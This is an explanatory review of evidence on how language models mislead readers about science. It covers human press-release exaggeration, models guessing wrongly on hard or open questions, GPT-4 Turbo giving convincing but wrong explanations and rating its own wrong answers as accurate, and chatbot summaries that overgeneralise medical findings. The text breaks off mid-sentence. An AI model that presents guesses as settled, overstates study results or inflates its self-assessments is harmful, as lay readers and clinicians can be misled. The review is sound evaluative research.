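# How language models mislead readers about science: the evidence on persuasive but unreliable explanations and summaries

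## Science explained by language models: tasks, terms and the human baseline

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are chatbots that run on such models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used these chatbots for science communication, which means explaining scientific findings to people who did not produce them, including the general public, doctors reading outside their specialty and researchers from other fields. Journalists, teachers and press officers used to do most of this work. The chatbots' explanations are usually clear and well organised, but some are wrong, or broader or more certain than the research supports. Readers without the training to check these explanations can judge them by little except how good they sound.

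### What people ask the models to do

The simplest request is a question with no document attached, which the model answers from what it learned in training. In *Generative AI in SciComm* (2026), an essay on the blog PLOS SciComm, Apeksha Srivastava describes asking ChatGPT to explain a black hole in simple words. ChatGPT compared it to a "super-powerful vacuum cleaner". A 12-year-old cousin found the comparison relatable and fascinating, but it is misleading because a black hole does not suck in distant objects any more than a star of the same mass would. When a question has no settled answer, or the model has no good basis for one, the best response may be abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown.

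Other users paste in an abstract or upload an article and ask for a summary or a rewrite in easier words. A plain-language summary is a short account of a study or review for readers without training in the field, and models now produce one in seconds. In a more complex task, the model searches the web or a database and combines many sources into a single answer with citations. More can go wrong here, because the model can pick a poor source, misreport a good one, or cite a work that does not support the claim.

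Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, list researchers, reporters and students among the people who use language models to summarize science, and note growing use in medical education and clinical practice. The only firm figure they cite is that the share of US teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2025. Because this figure covers every school subject and only one product, it shows that the practice has become more common among teenagers but doesn't measure how many people learn science this way.

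Most of these people use a website or an app. Researchers often use a programming interface, which lets them set the model's temperature, or how randomly it chooses words (0 is the least random). ChatGPT's users cannot change this setting. The chatbot is usually assumed to run at 0.7, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details. An experiment run at temperature 0 may therefore not reflect what a student sees.

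### True, faithful, certain, convincing

People who complain that a chatbot "got the science wrong" can mean several things, which an invented trial helps to separate. Suppose researchers give a new drug, belorin, to 120 adults aged 50 to 70 with mildly high blood pressure, and a placebo to 120 similar adults. After twelve weeks, blood pressure has fallen further in the belorin group. The researchers write that belorin may lower blood pressure in adults aged 50 to 70 with mild hypertension, and that it does not harm the kidneys.

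Suppose later work shows that belorin does harm the kidneys. A model that summarised the paper as "Belorin does not harm the kidneys" reproduced its source exactly, but the summary is false. It fails on factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world.

A faithful summary or rewrite conveys what its source conveys, no more and no less. "Belorin may lower blood pressure in adults" is unfaithful because it omits the age range and the mildness of the condition. The sentence might still be true, but the trial didn't test younger adults, so the paper can't show whether it is. A conclusion broader than the one in the source is an overgeneralisation. Overgeneralisations often take the form of a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier. An example is "statins reduce heart attacks", which doesn't specify whether it applies to all statins or all patients.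 Peters and Chin-Yee counted generics in model summaries, along with shifts from past to present tense and from description to recommendation. They compared the summaries with the original texts and did not judge whether the scientists' own generalisations were warranted, so their error rates measure only unfaithfulness.

Hallucination, a wider term, means content a model produces that is false or has no basis in its source. For example, a summary of the belorin paper would contain a hallucination if it reported a drop in strokes, because the trial never counted strokes.

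The sentence "Belorin lowers blood pressure in adults aged 50 to 70 with mild hypertension" matches the paper on the drug, the group and the outcome, but it omits the word "may". A word or phrase that marks uncertainty is called a hedge. Removing one raises the text's expressed certainty, which is how certain its claim sounds, whatever the evidence. Strictly speaking, this is also a breach of faithfulness, but it should be measured separately because a check that only compares facts would miss it. For this reason, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat expressed certainty as a separate axis from factuality. They also separate it from calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy, in a model or in a reader judging it. A model that is right on seven of every ten answers it rates as 70% likely is well calibrated at that level. Establishing this takes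 many answers, so a single sentence isn't enough.

The last version reads, "In a 12-week placebo-controlled trial (n = 240), findings were compatible with a modest antihypertensive effect in adults aged 50–70 with mild hypertension." It is faithful and suitably cautious, but many lay readers would probably find it unpersuasive. In that case it would fail on convincingness, which is how persuasive readers find a text. Researchers measure convincingness by asking readers for ratings. The blunter sentence without the hedge might well score higher, but a low rating is not evidence of an error.

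### From source to reader

To explain a finding to the public, a language model processes a source, usually a published paper, or draws on similar material from its training. It then writes a text, which a reader may believe, doubt, half remember or skip. Most studies examine only one step in this process. Some researchers compare texts with their sources and report an error rate. Others give texts to readers and report ratings of trust or quality, or test what the readers believe afterwards.

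Results from one link do not carry over to the next. If 40% of a model's summaries overgeneralise, the share of readers left with a false belief may be different, or even zero, because readers may have discounted the claim or never taken in the wrong detail. A high trust rating does not show that readers were misled either, since the text they trusted may have been accurate. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers can detect it only if they know which outputs were wrong and measure acceptance of those separately, because a reader who accepts everything will appear to have good judgement whenever the model is right.

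In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) measured how readers are affected by "spin", reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results support, whether or not the writer meant to. They rewrote 30 published stories about drug research to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 900 members of an online community, nearly all of them patients, to read one story with or without it. Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 7.6 and 5.8 for early trials without randomisation, and 7.2 and 4.9 for large randomised trials.

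Those differences are large, and random assignment means that the wording caused them. But the researchers chose stories with a lot of spin, and their rewrites also added explicit cautions, for example that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for use in patients. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding cautions. They also don't show how common spin is, and because journalists wrote the original stories, applying the result to chatbots requires separate evidence that models write in a similar way.

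### How much human writers exaggerate

Language models are compared with human writers, whose own standard is not very high. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Coders looked at advice to readers, causal claims based on correlational studies, and claims about humans based on research in animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale that runs from no statement, through "associated with", "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it ranked higher on the scale than anything in the paper.

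Of the press releases to which each test applied, 40% gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% made a stronger inference to humans. When the press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The figures were 86% and 10% for inference to humans, and 58% and 17% for advice. Journalists seem to have passed on exaggeration that universities introduced, though an observational study cannot prove it. Exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to get into the news.

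Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009) had raised the same suspicion in *Lost in Translation?*, an earlier and much smaller study. They compared 23 press releases on genetic research, covering several cancers, smoking and obesity, with 71 news stories. The news stories did not make clearly more deterministic claims than the releases, and oversimplified phrases such as "fat gene" already appeared in the releases. The study did not compare either with the journal papers, so it cannot show how far they had moved from the science.

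Some spin starts with the scientists themselves. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 randomised trials that had press releases. It found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. It also traced 41 of the trials into news coverage. Of the 17 with spin in the abstract, 16 had the same spin in the press release and then in the news. Of the 24 without spin in the abstract, only three had a press release with spin. This matters for language models because users often paste in an abstract, and even a faithful summary will repeat any spin it contains.

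Later work mostly supports the earlier findings on causal claims but makes those on advice less clear. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to 534 press releases from leading journals and found lower rates of exaggeration, 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. In the news stories, the rates were 27% and 38%. The news was far more likely to include a caveat when the press release did, and there was no sign that caveats reduced coverage.

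*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) then repeated the university study on 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The causal result held up well, with 82% of news stories exaggerating causal claims when the press release did and 16% when it did not. The earlier link for exaggerated advice did not reappear. Bratton and colleagues suspected that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study ties chocolate to lower disease risk and a press officer adds a reminder not to overindulge, the reminder counts as exaggerated advice under their coding scheme. Press releases may also have improved, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported a fall in causal overstatement after the 2014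 study.

The figure now used as the human benchmark comes from this literature. Belem and colleagues say that around 30% of scientific findings become inflated in the media, citing Brechman and colleagues, the 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues, and *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024). Brechman and colleagues did not measure whether news stories departed from the papers, and the 2016 study measured advice and causal wording. The closest match comes from Wührl and colleagues, who report that 33.0% of findings were stated with more certainty in the news story than in the paper.

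They got that number from about 800 pairs of sentences, each matching a finding in a paper with a news report or tweet about it. They kept only pairs with closely matching content and dropped those that were almost identical. Crowdworkers with at least an undergraduate degree in the field or a related one rated each sentence on a four-point scale from uncertain to certain, and a statistical model combined their ratings, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. Agreement on certainty was low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

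Taken as a whole, the data do not show a strong human lean towards overstating certainty. Across news and tweets together, 60% of findings changed their level of certainty. About 33% became more certain, which leaves roughly 27% that became less certain, and with raters this inconsistent, some of the change in both directions is probably noise. Human writers leaned more clearly towards making findings broader. In news stories, 42.5% of findings became broader and 28.5% narrower; in tweets, 67.4% became broader and 16.5% narrower.

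A study's headline rate depends even more on its definitions than on its choice of material. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News*, counted any of a long list of faults as spin and found at least one in 88% of 130 news items. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, scored causal words from a fixed list in 61 press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated head impacts. By their count, 63.9% of the releases used stronger causal language than the abstract, but they included any difference above zero, and scoring words from a list does not show what a sentence is about.

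Results can differ widely even when the sentence pairs come from the same source. Belem and colleagues used a model to compare the two versions of a finding side by side, with "no clear difference" as an option, and found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of the human-written news versions. A fair comparison between models and people therefore needs the same measure for both. Peters and Chin-Yee used the same coding for model summaries and expert-written digests of the same medical articles, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the model summaries.

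## Wrong answers to hard science questions and how convincing they seem

When a chatbot answers a science question with no document to work from, the main risk is that the answer is false and the reader doesn't notice. Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, whose title refers to an American astrophysicist known for explaining science on television. They counted how often models got difficult questions wrong, then showed some of the explanations to people trained in the subject to see whether the wrong ones convinced them.

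### The questions in SCiPS-QA

SCiPS-QA (Specially Challenging Problems in Science – Question Answering) is a dataset of 742 yes/no questions. It has 510 closed questions, which have an answer in the scientific literature, and 232 open questions, which nobody had settled.

To make the closed questions, the researchers listed difficult topics, took each topic's summary from Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write yes/no questions and answers from it. They checked by hand that each question required reasoning and that the answer was correct. The open questions came from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems, research blogs and a list of open questions in theoretical computer science. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turned some of those entries into questions.

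Physics, mathematics and chemistry supply 467 of the 510 closed questions in SCiPS-QA, and mathematics alone supplies 143 of the 232 open ones. Biology has 15 questions, only one of them closed, and medicine has none. The questions therefore test specialist knowledge and are very different from the ones about diet or drugs that many people ask chatbots. They are also hard. On samples of 40 questions per subject, GPT-4 Turbo did worse on SCiPS-QA than on two established science benchmarks that the team had converted to the same yes/no format.

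The closed questions have two drawbacks. The team tested GPT-4 Turbo on questions it had drafted, which may have raised its score. It is also hard to write a yes/no question about advanced science that has exactly one right answer. One example in the prompt for drafting the questions asks whether the solution to "an NP-hard optimization problem" can be approximated efficiently within a constant factor. (NP-hard problems are ones for which nobody knows a fast exact method.) The example's answer is no, which is right only if "an" means "every". For some of these problems, such as finding the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network, a simple method always gets within a factor of two. If ambiguities like this survived the hand check, some of the reported errors are mistakes in the answer key.

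### How the models scored

Bajpai and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 whose weights anyone can download. Each model could answer "yes", "no" or "I do not know". The prompt included four worked examples, and the correct answer to two of them was "I do not know", which made it clear that abstaining was allowed. Abstaining was the only correct response to an open question, but on a closed question it counted the same as a wrong answer. Each model answered every question once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 1.

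The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the models. The first three columns of figures are based on the single answer at temperature 0, and the last is based on the most common of the ten answers.

| Model | All questions | Closed | Open | All questions, most common of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.432 | 0.651 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.576 | 0.691 | 0.340 | 0.597 |
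| Llama-3-70B | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.582 | 0.605 |
| Llama-3-70B-instruct | 0.628 | 0.780 | 0.293 | 0.623 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.608 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.423 | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.426 |

GPT-4 Turbo got a quarter of the closed questions wrong, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. One of its explanations was wrong about whether air can cast a shadow (it can, when the air's refractive index is uneven), and another was wrong about the symmetry of a ruthenium compound. On the open questions, to which nobody knew the answer, GPT-4 Turbo still gave a definite yes or no 57% of the time.

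Meta's Llama-3-70B had the best overall score, but its comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is uneven. The OpenAI models had to write out their reasoning before answering, while the downloadable models could produce only a few characters. The researchers also compressed the largest Llama models to fit them on a single chip, which can reduce accuracy. In the repeated runs, Llama-3-70B lost its lead, falling to 0.605 while GPT-4 Turbo stayed at 0.651.

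A model can score well on open questions without being able to tell them from closed ones. If it always chose "I do not know", it would get every open question right and score 0.313 overall. Llama-2-70B may have been doing something similar. It had the highest score on open questions but got only half of the closed questions right, and its open score fell to 0.232 in the repeated runs.

With that caution, the "instruct" or "chat" version in both 70B pairs did better than the original model on closed questions and much worse on open ones. These versions are the same models after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Llama-3-70B abstained on 58% of open questions and its instruct version on 29%. The smallest Llama-2 model showed the opposite pattern, but without the extra training it produced hardly any usable answers, so its result is weak evidence about abstention.

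### Guessing in current models

These scores are out of date because OpenAI and Meta have released several generations of models since. Part of the answer key is outdated too. For example, Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics included the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. "I do not know" is no longer the right answer to any question drawn from that case, and a current model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Anyone running SCiPS-QA on a 2026 model would first have to check whether all 232 questions labelled open are still open.

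More recent evidence on abstention comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. Its benchmark AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in six areas: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models must write their answers rather than pick from a list. As with SCiPS-QA, a language model wrote the questions, here from academic and industry sources, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience*.

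The benchmark separates wrong answers from abstentions, which the SCiPS-QA score for closed questions does not. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is narrower than the usual meaning of hallucination. It measures how often a model guessed wrong instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

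Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at their maximum effort setting, which lets them reason longest.

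GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all questions. For three of the models, the October figures allow a rough conversion to wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, which is about 5 wrong answers per 100. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% correctly and gave about 2 wrong answers per 100. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (correct answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) and the 50% rate imply about 65 correct and 17 wrong.

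Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its answers were less reliable. Excluding partial answers, about 79% of Opus's definite answers were right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's. Readers who can check the answers may prefer Opus, but those who can't have more reason to prefer Carbon, which abstains more often.

Newer models do not always guess less. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, only four of the 40 models it tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score, 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a version that leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's guessing rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial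 Analysis Intelligence Index*. But the rate rose from Argon to Carbon, and again from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the usual training and testing rewards guessing over leaving a blank, so a more capable model won't necessarily abstain more often.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on AA-Omniscience and the 57% of open questions that GPT-4 Turbo answered in 2024 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed. To abstain on an open question in SCiPS-QA, a model has to identify that the field hasn't settled it. The AA-Omniscience questions all have known answers, so abstaining there depends on detecting gaps in the model's own knowledge. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, and the 2026 figures don't measure how often current models present an unsolved problem as solved.

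### Checking a model by asking it again

Software may be able to catch the errors a model makes when it should have abstained. One well-known method checks an answer against other answers from the same model, without a database of facts. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while details it invents will vary. For example, a model that doesn't know where an obscure chemist was born may name a different town each time it is asked.

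SelfCheckGPT takes one main answer and draws N further answers to the same question at a higher temperature. It then compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the extra answers. In general form, the score for sentence i is

S(i) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) ÷ N

where d₁ is how far the first extra answer disagrees with the sentence, from 0 (full support) to 1 (none), and so on up to d_N. The simplest way to get these numbers is to ask a language model whether the extra answer supports the sentence, and to count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If nine of ten extra answers support the sentence and one does not, the score is 0.1. Other versions use a program that detects contradictions, or one that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up.

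Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT identified the faulty sentences better than methods that used the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words.

The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. If a model always answers that air cannot cast a shadow because it is transparent, all ten extra answers support the wrong sentence, every d is 0, and the score is 0, the same as a true statement would get. The formula measures consistency, which is good evidence of truth only when errors are random. A model can repeat a widespread misconception, or a plausible argument with one step missing, as consistently as it repeats a fact.

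GPT-4 Turbo seems to make this stable kind of error on SCiPS-QA. Bajpai and colleagues coded yes, no and "I do not know" as 1, 2 and 3 and calculated the standard deviation of the ten answers to each question. GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 0.193, the lowest of any model. For comparison, nine "yes" answers and one "no" give a standard deviation of about 0.3. Taking the most common of the ten answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy only from 0.646 to 0.651, as one would expect if the model mostly repeated the same mistakes.

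The team ran three versions of SelfCheckGPT on the explanations and found no conclusive evidence of hallucination in the OpenAI models, despite their many wrong answers. The version based on similarity in meaning gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a lower average hallucination score than GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-3.5 Turbo made more mistakes. The paper is inconsistent about whether that difference was statistically significant. In the main text, the researchers write that they could not reject the hypothesis that the models' averages were equal, but in the appendix they reject it for every pair of models, with p-values as low as 5 × 10⁻²¹. The main text is probably mistaken, since the appendix gives the actual tests.

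An average for a whole model is an indirect test. It would be more useful to know whether a model's wrong explanations get higher scores than its right ones, but the reported SelfCheckGPT results don't separate them. In a related check that comes closer, GPT-4 Turbo rated how much each of its explanations differed from its ten repeated attempts. It reported very little difference for most of them, whether the answer was right or wrong.

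### Models as judges of explanations

A simpler approach is to show a model an explanation and ask whether it is correct. Bajpai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate how factually accurate and how convincing all three OpenAI models' explanations were, on a scale of 1 to 5, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate its own explanations. A perfect checker would give every wrong explanation a 1 and every right one a 5.

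Neither model could reliably tell correct explanations from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo often gave the top mark of 5 for factual accuracy to most of the wrong explanations, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it to an even larger share of its own wrong ones. The convincingness ratings showed the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence. Rating a wrong explanation 5 for accuracy is a mistake, while rating it convincing may not be, because a wrong explanation can be convincing.

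GPT-4 Turbo gave more top marks for convincingness than GPT-3.5 Turbo, to both right and wrong explanations. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that it was the worse checker, but their results show more clearly that it was the more lenient one. A checker that adds a point to every mark will give more wrong explanations a 5, yet it may separate right from wrong just as well as a stricter one. The gap between each model's marks for right and wrong explanations would be a better basis for ranking the two than the number of 5s.

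This generosity is a problem for chatbot users, though. Someone who asks whether an explanation is correct learns little from a yes if the model would also have rated most of its wrong explanations as correct. The result applies to two models from 2023 and 2024, which had no expert-written explanation for comparison. It doesn't show how well current models check their own work, or how well models do so when they can look up sources.

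### What the human raters found convincing

In the last part of the study, people rated the explanations instead of models. The researchers randomly picked 30 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, from each of four subjects (physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science), for 120 pairs in total. Two evaluators per subject rated how convincing each explanation was, from 1 to 5, using the same instructions as the models. One group saw the explanation with GPT-4 Turbo's final answer, while the other saw only the explanation.

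All eight evaluators were men aged 20 to 25 with at least a graduate degree in their subject. Given their ages, they were probably recent graduates, and Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that none was highly experienced.

People did better than the models, consistently giving higher ratings to explanations that led to a correct answer. Most of those explanations got a 5 or close to it, but a "considerable fraction" of the explanations behind wrong answers also scored above 3. Bajpai and colleagues call this their most concerning finding and warn that chatbots could spread scientific misunderstandings widely.

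The finding is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show how common the problem is. If GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about as often in this sample as in the whole dataset, only about 40 of the 120 explanations led to a wrong answer, or about ten per subject. The researchers also describe the size of the effect as a "considerable fraction" in their results but "a significant majority of incorrect answers" in their conclusion, and they give no percentage with either phrase.

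The paper is just as unclear about whether seeing the model's answer helped evaluators. According to the introduction, GPT-4 Turbo's persuasive style deceived people "particularly when answers are included in the response". But according to the caption to the chart of human ratings, "humans provide better judgement with the answer." The results section could support either reading. It reports that evaluators "tend to judge incorrect responses better" when they can see the answer, which might mean that they rated the wrong explanations more highly or that they judged them more accurately.

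The next sentence of the results is evidence for accuracy, because the researchers suggest there that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reasoned correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. Someone who saw only the reasoning would have had no reason to mark it down, but someone who also saw the answer could have noticed that it didn't follow. Some correct explanations also scored as low as 3 when the answer was hidden, which again suggests that seeing the answer helped. On balance, the caption is probably right and the introduction wrong.

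In any case, the design could not have shown whether seeing the answers affected the ratings. There were two evaluators per subject and two groups rating the same explanations, so each group apparently had one person per subject. If the physicist who saw the answers was stricter than the one who did not, their ratings would differ even if seeing the answers had no effect.

GPT-4 Turbo may sometimes have reasoned well and then answered wrongly, which also weakens the main finding. The study sorted explanations into correct and incorrect by their final yes or no, because it had no expert-written reasoning to compare them with. Some of the "incorrect" explanations that people found convincing may therefore have been largely sound. Others may have been careful arguments for one side of an open question, wrong only in presenting it as settled.

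A high rating also does not show that anyone was deceived, since a careful reader can find an argument persuasive and still doubt its conclusion. Nobody asked the evaluators whether they believed the answer or would act on it, and none of them was a lay reader. People without a science degree might well be easier to mislead about quantum mechanics, but testing this would take a larger experiment that measures what they believe.

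## Summaries that claim more than the study found

A model given a paper to summarize doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, which removes one source of error. But its summary can still claim more than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee tested this by collecting 4,900 summaries from ten models and checking whether the summaries stated broader conclusions than the original texts.

### What counted as an overgeneralisation

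The researchers took 25 abstracts from each of eight journals. Four are general medical journals (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*), and the others are *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of these 200 abstracts, and the other 600 were of 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals.

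Two coders then labelled every text, original or summary, as "restricted" or "generalised". They labelled a text "generalised" if its claims about results included a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

A summary can turn a finding about particular patients into a general claim. One trial compared aspirin with enoxaparin for preventing blood clots in people having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. According to its abstract, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of symptomatic clots within 90 days. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study suggests "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations, leaving out both the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis.

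A summary can overstate a study's result by changing it from the past tense to the present, which turns a finding about the participants into a general claim. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature beats in the heart's upper chambers than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

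A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation. Researchers who studied the design of government messages wrote that their findings "have immediate implications for government communicators". According to Claude 2's summary, those communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

LLaMA 3.3's summary of a diabetes trial could mislead a doctor. The researchers concluded that dulaglutide, given once a week at 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin, and had no effect on body mass index. The model reduced this to the claim that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with the disease.

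A doctor would look up the dose anyway, but the other omissions are harder to correct. Someone who read only the summary could assume that the drug worked better than an existing treatment, when the trial compared it with a placebo. They could expect a young patient to lose weight, as adults on this type of drug often do. They could also take "safe" to mean safe for years of use, although the trial's conclusion covered 26 weeks and included no claim about safety.

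### What the count measures in practice

Some of the three shifts were more common than others. Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown for the four older models, chosen in January 2024 when the study began. When simply asked for a summary, these models turned a non-generic claim into a generic one in 13 to 53 of 200 summaries, and a description into a recommendation in only three to six. All four dropped recommendations more often than they added them, so they don't seem to strengthen a paper's advice the way press officers often did.

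The same breakdown shows that the main count is, in effect, a count of changes in tense. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries with a newly generalised conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions. A generic is always in the present tense and a recommendation nearly always is, so a summary can hardly become "generalised" without gaining a present-tense claim.

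The dulaglutide summary changed the tense and also dropped important limits. In other summaries, little changed except the tense. In one published example, DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery and cancer kept the patients (adults with obesity), the comparison (no surgery) and the cautious word "associated". The main difference is that it used "is associated" where the researchers had written "was associated". Each summary counts as one overgeneralisation, though only the dulaglutide summary would be likely to mislead a doctor.

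### Results by model

All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then across all the prompts the researchers tried on that model.

| Text | Access | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
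| Original abstracts | – | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | Programming interface | 19 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Website | 31 | 24–39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Programming interface | 34 | 34–46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Website | 40 | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Website | 41 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | Website | 46 | 46–87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Programming interface | 50 | 50–56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Programming interface | 51 | 51 |
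| ChatGPT-4o | Website | 65 | 65–80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Programming interface | 89 | 76–93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the 20 originals to get an overgeneralisation rate. Their best-known result, a range of 26 to 73%, covers DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The low end is DeepSeek with a plain request (46 minus 20). The high end is LLaMA 3.3 with its worst prompt (93 minus 20), even though that prompt asked for accuracy.

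*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's own university, Utrecht, described this as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is right for one model and one prompt, but the conclusions were broader than the source, and nobody had checked whether they were inaccurate.

In one respect, the subtracted rates understate how often the models broaden conclusions, because a summary can broaden a conclusion only if the original was restricted. Of the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 after a plain request, ChatGPT-4o 48, DeepSeek 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.

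Claude's good reputation on this test needs some qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and that six of the other seven models did. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries (p = 0.064) and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 (p = 0.047), so a difference of one summary put only ChatGPT-4.5 below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis because they were running several, and by that standard ChatGPT-4.5 did not differ significantly either.

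Comparing each abstract directly with its summary makes Claude look worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 restricted conclusions and narrowed only two general ones. If it had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Claude 2 showed no such tendency. The newer Claude models did overgeneralise, but far less than LLaMA 3.3 or ChatGPT-4o.

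The results also depend heavily on the journals. Subtracting the counts for the medical abstracts from those for all 200 gives the figures for the other 100. Of these originals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, compared with between 83 and 91 of the older models' summaries, so on balance the models added almost none. The researchers did not test the six newer models on these abstracts. They therefore found a tendency to turn the restrained conclusions of medical abstracts, whose journals tend to prefer the past tense for results, into generalised ones. This tendency may not apply to summaries of physics or psychology.

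### Why "39 times more likely" misleads

Peters and Chin-Yee report their main comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. For the medical abstracts and LLaMA 3.3's summaries of them after a plain request, the sums are:

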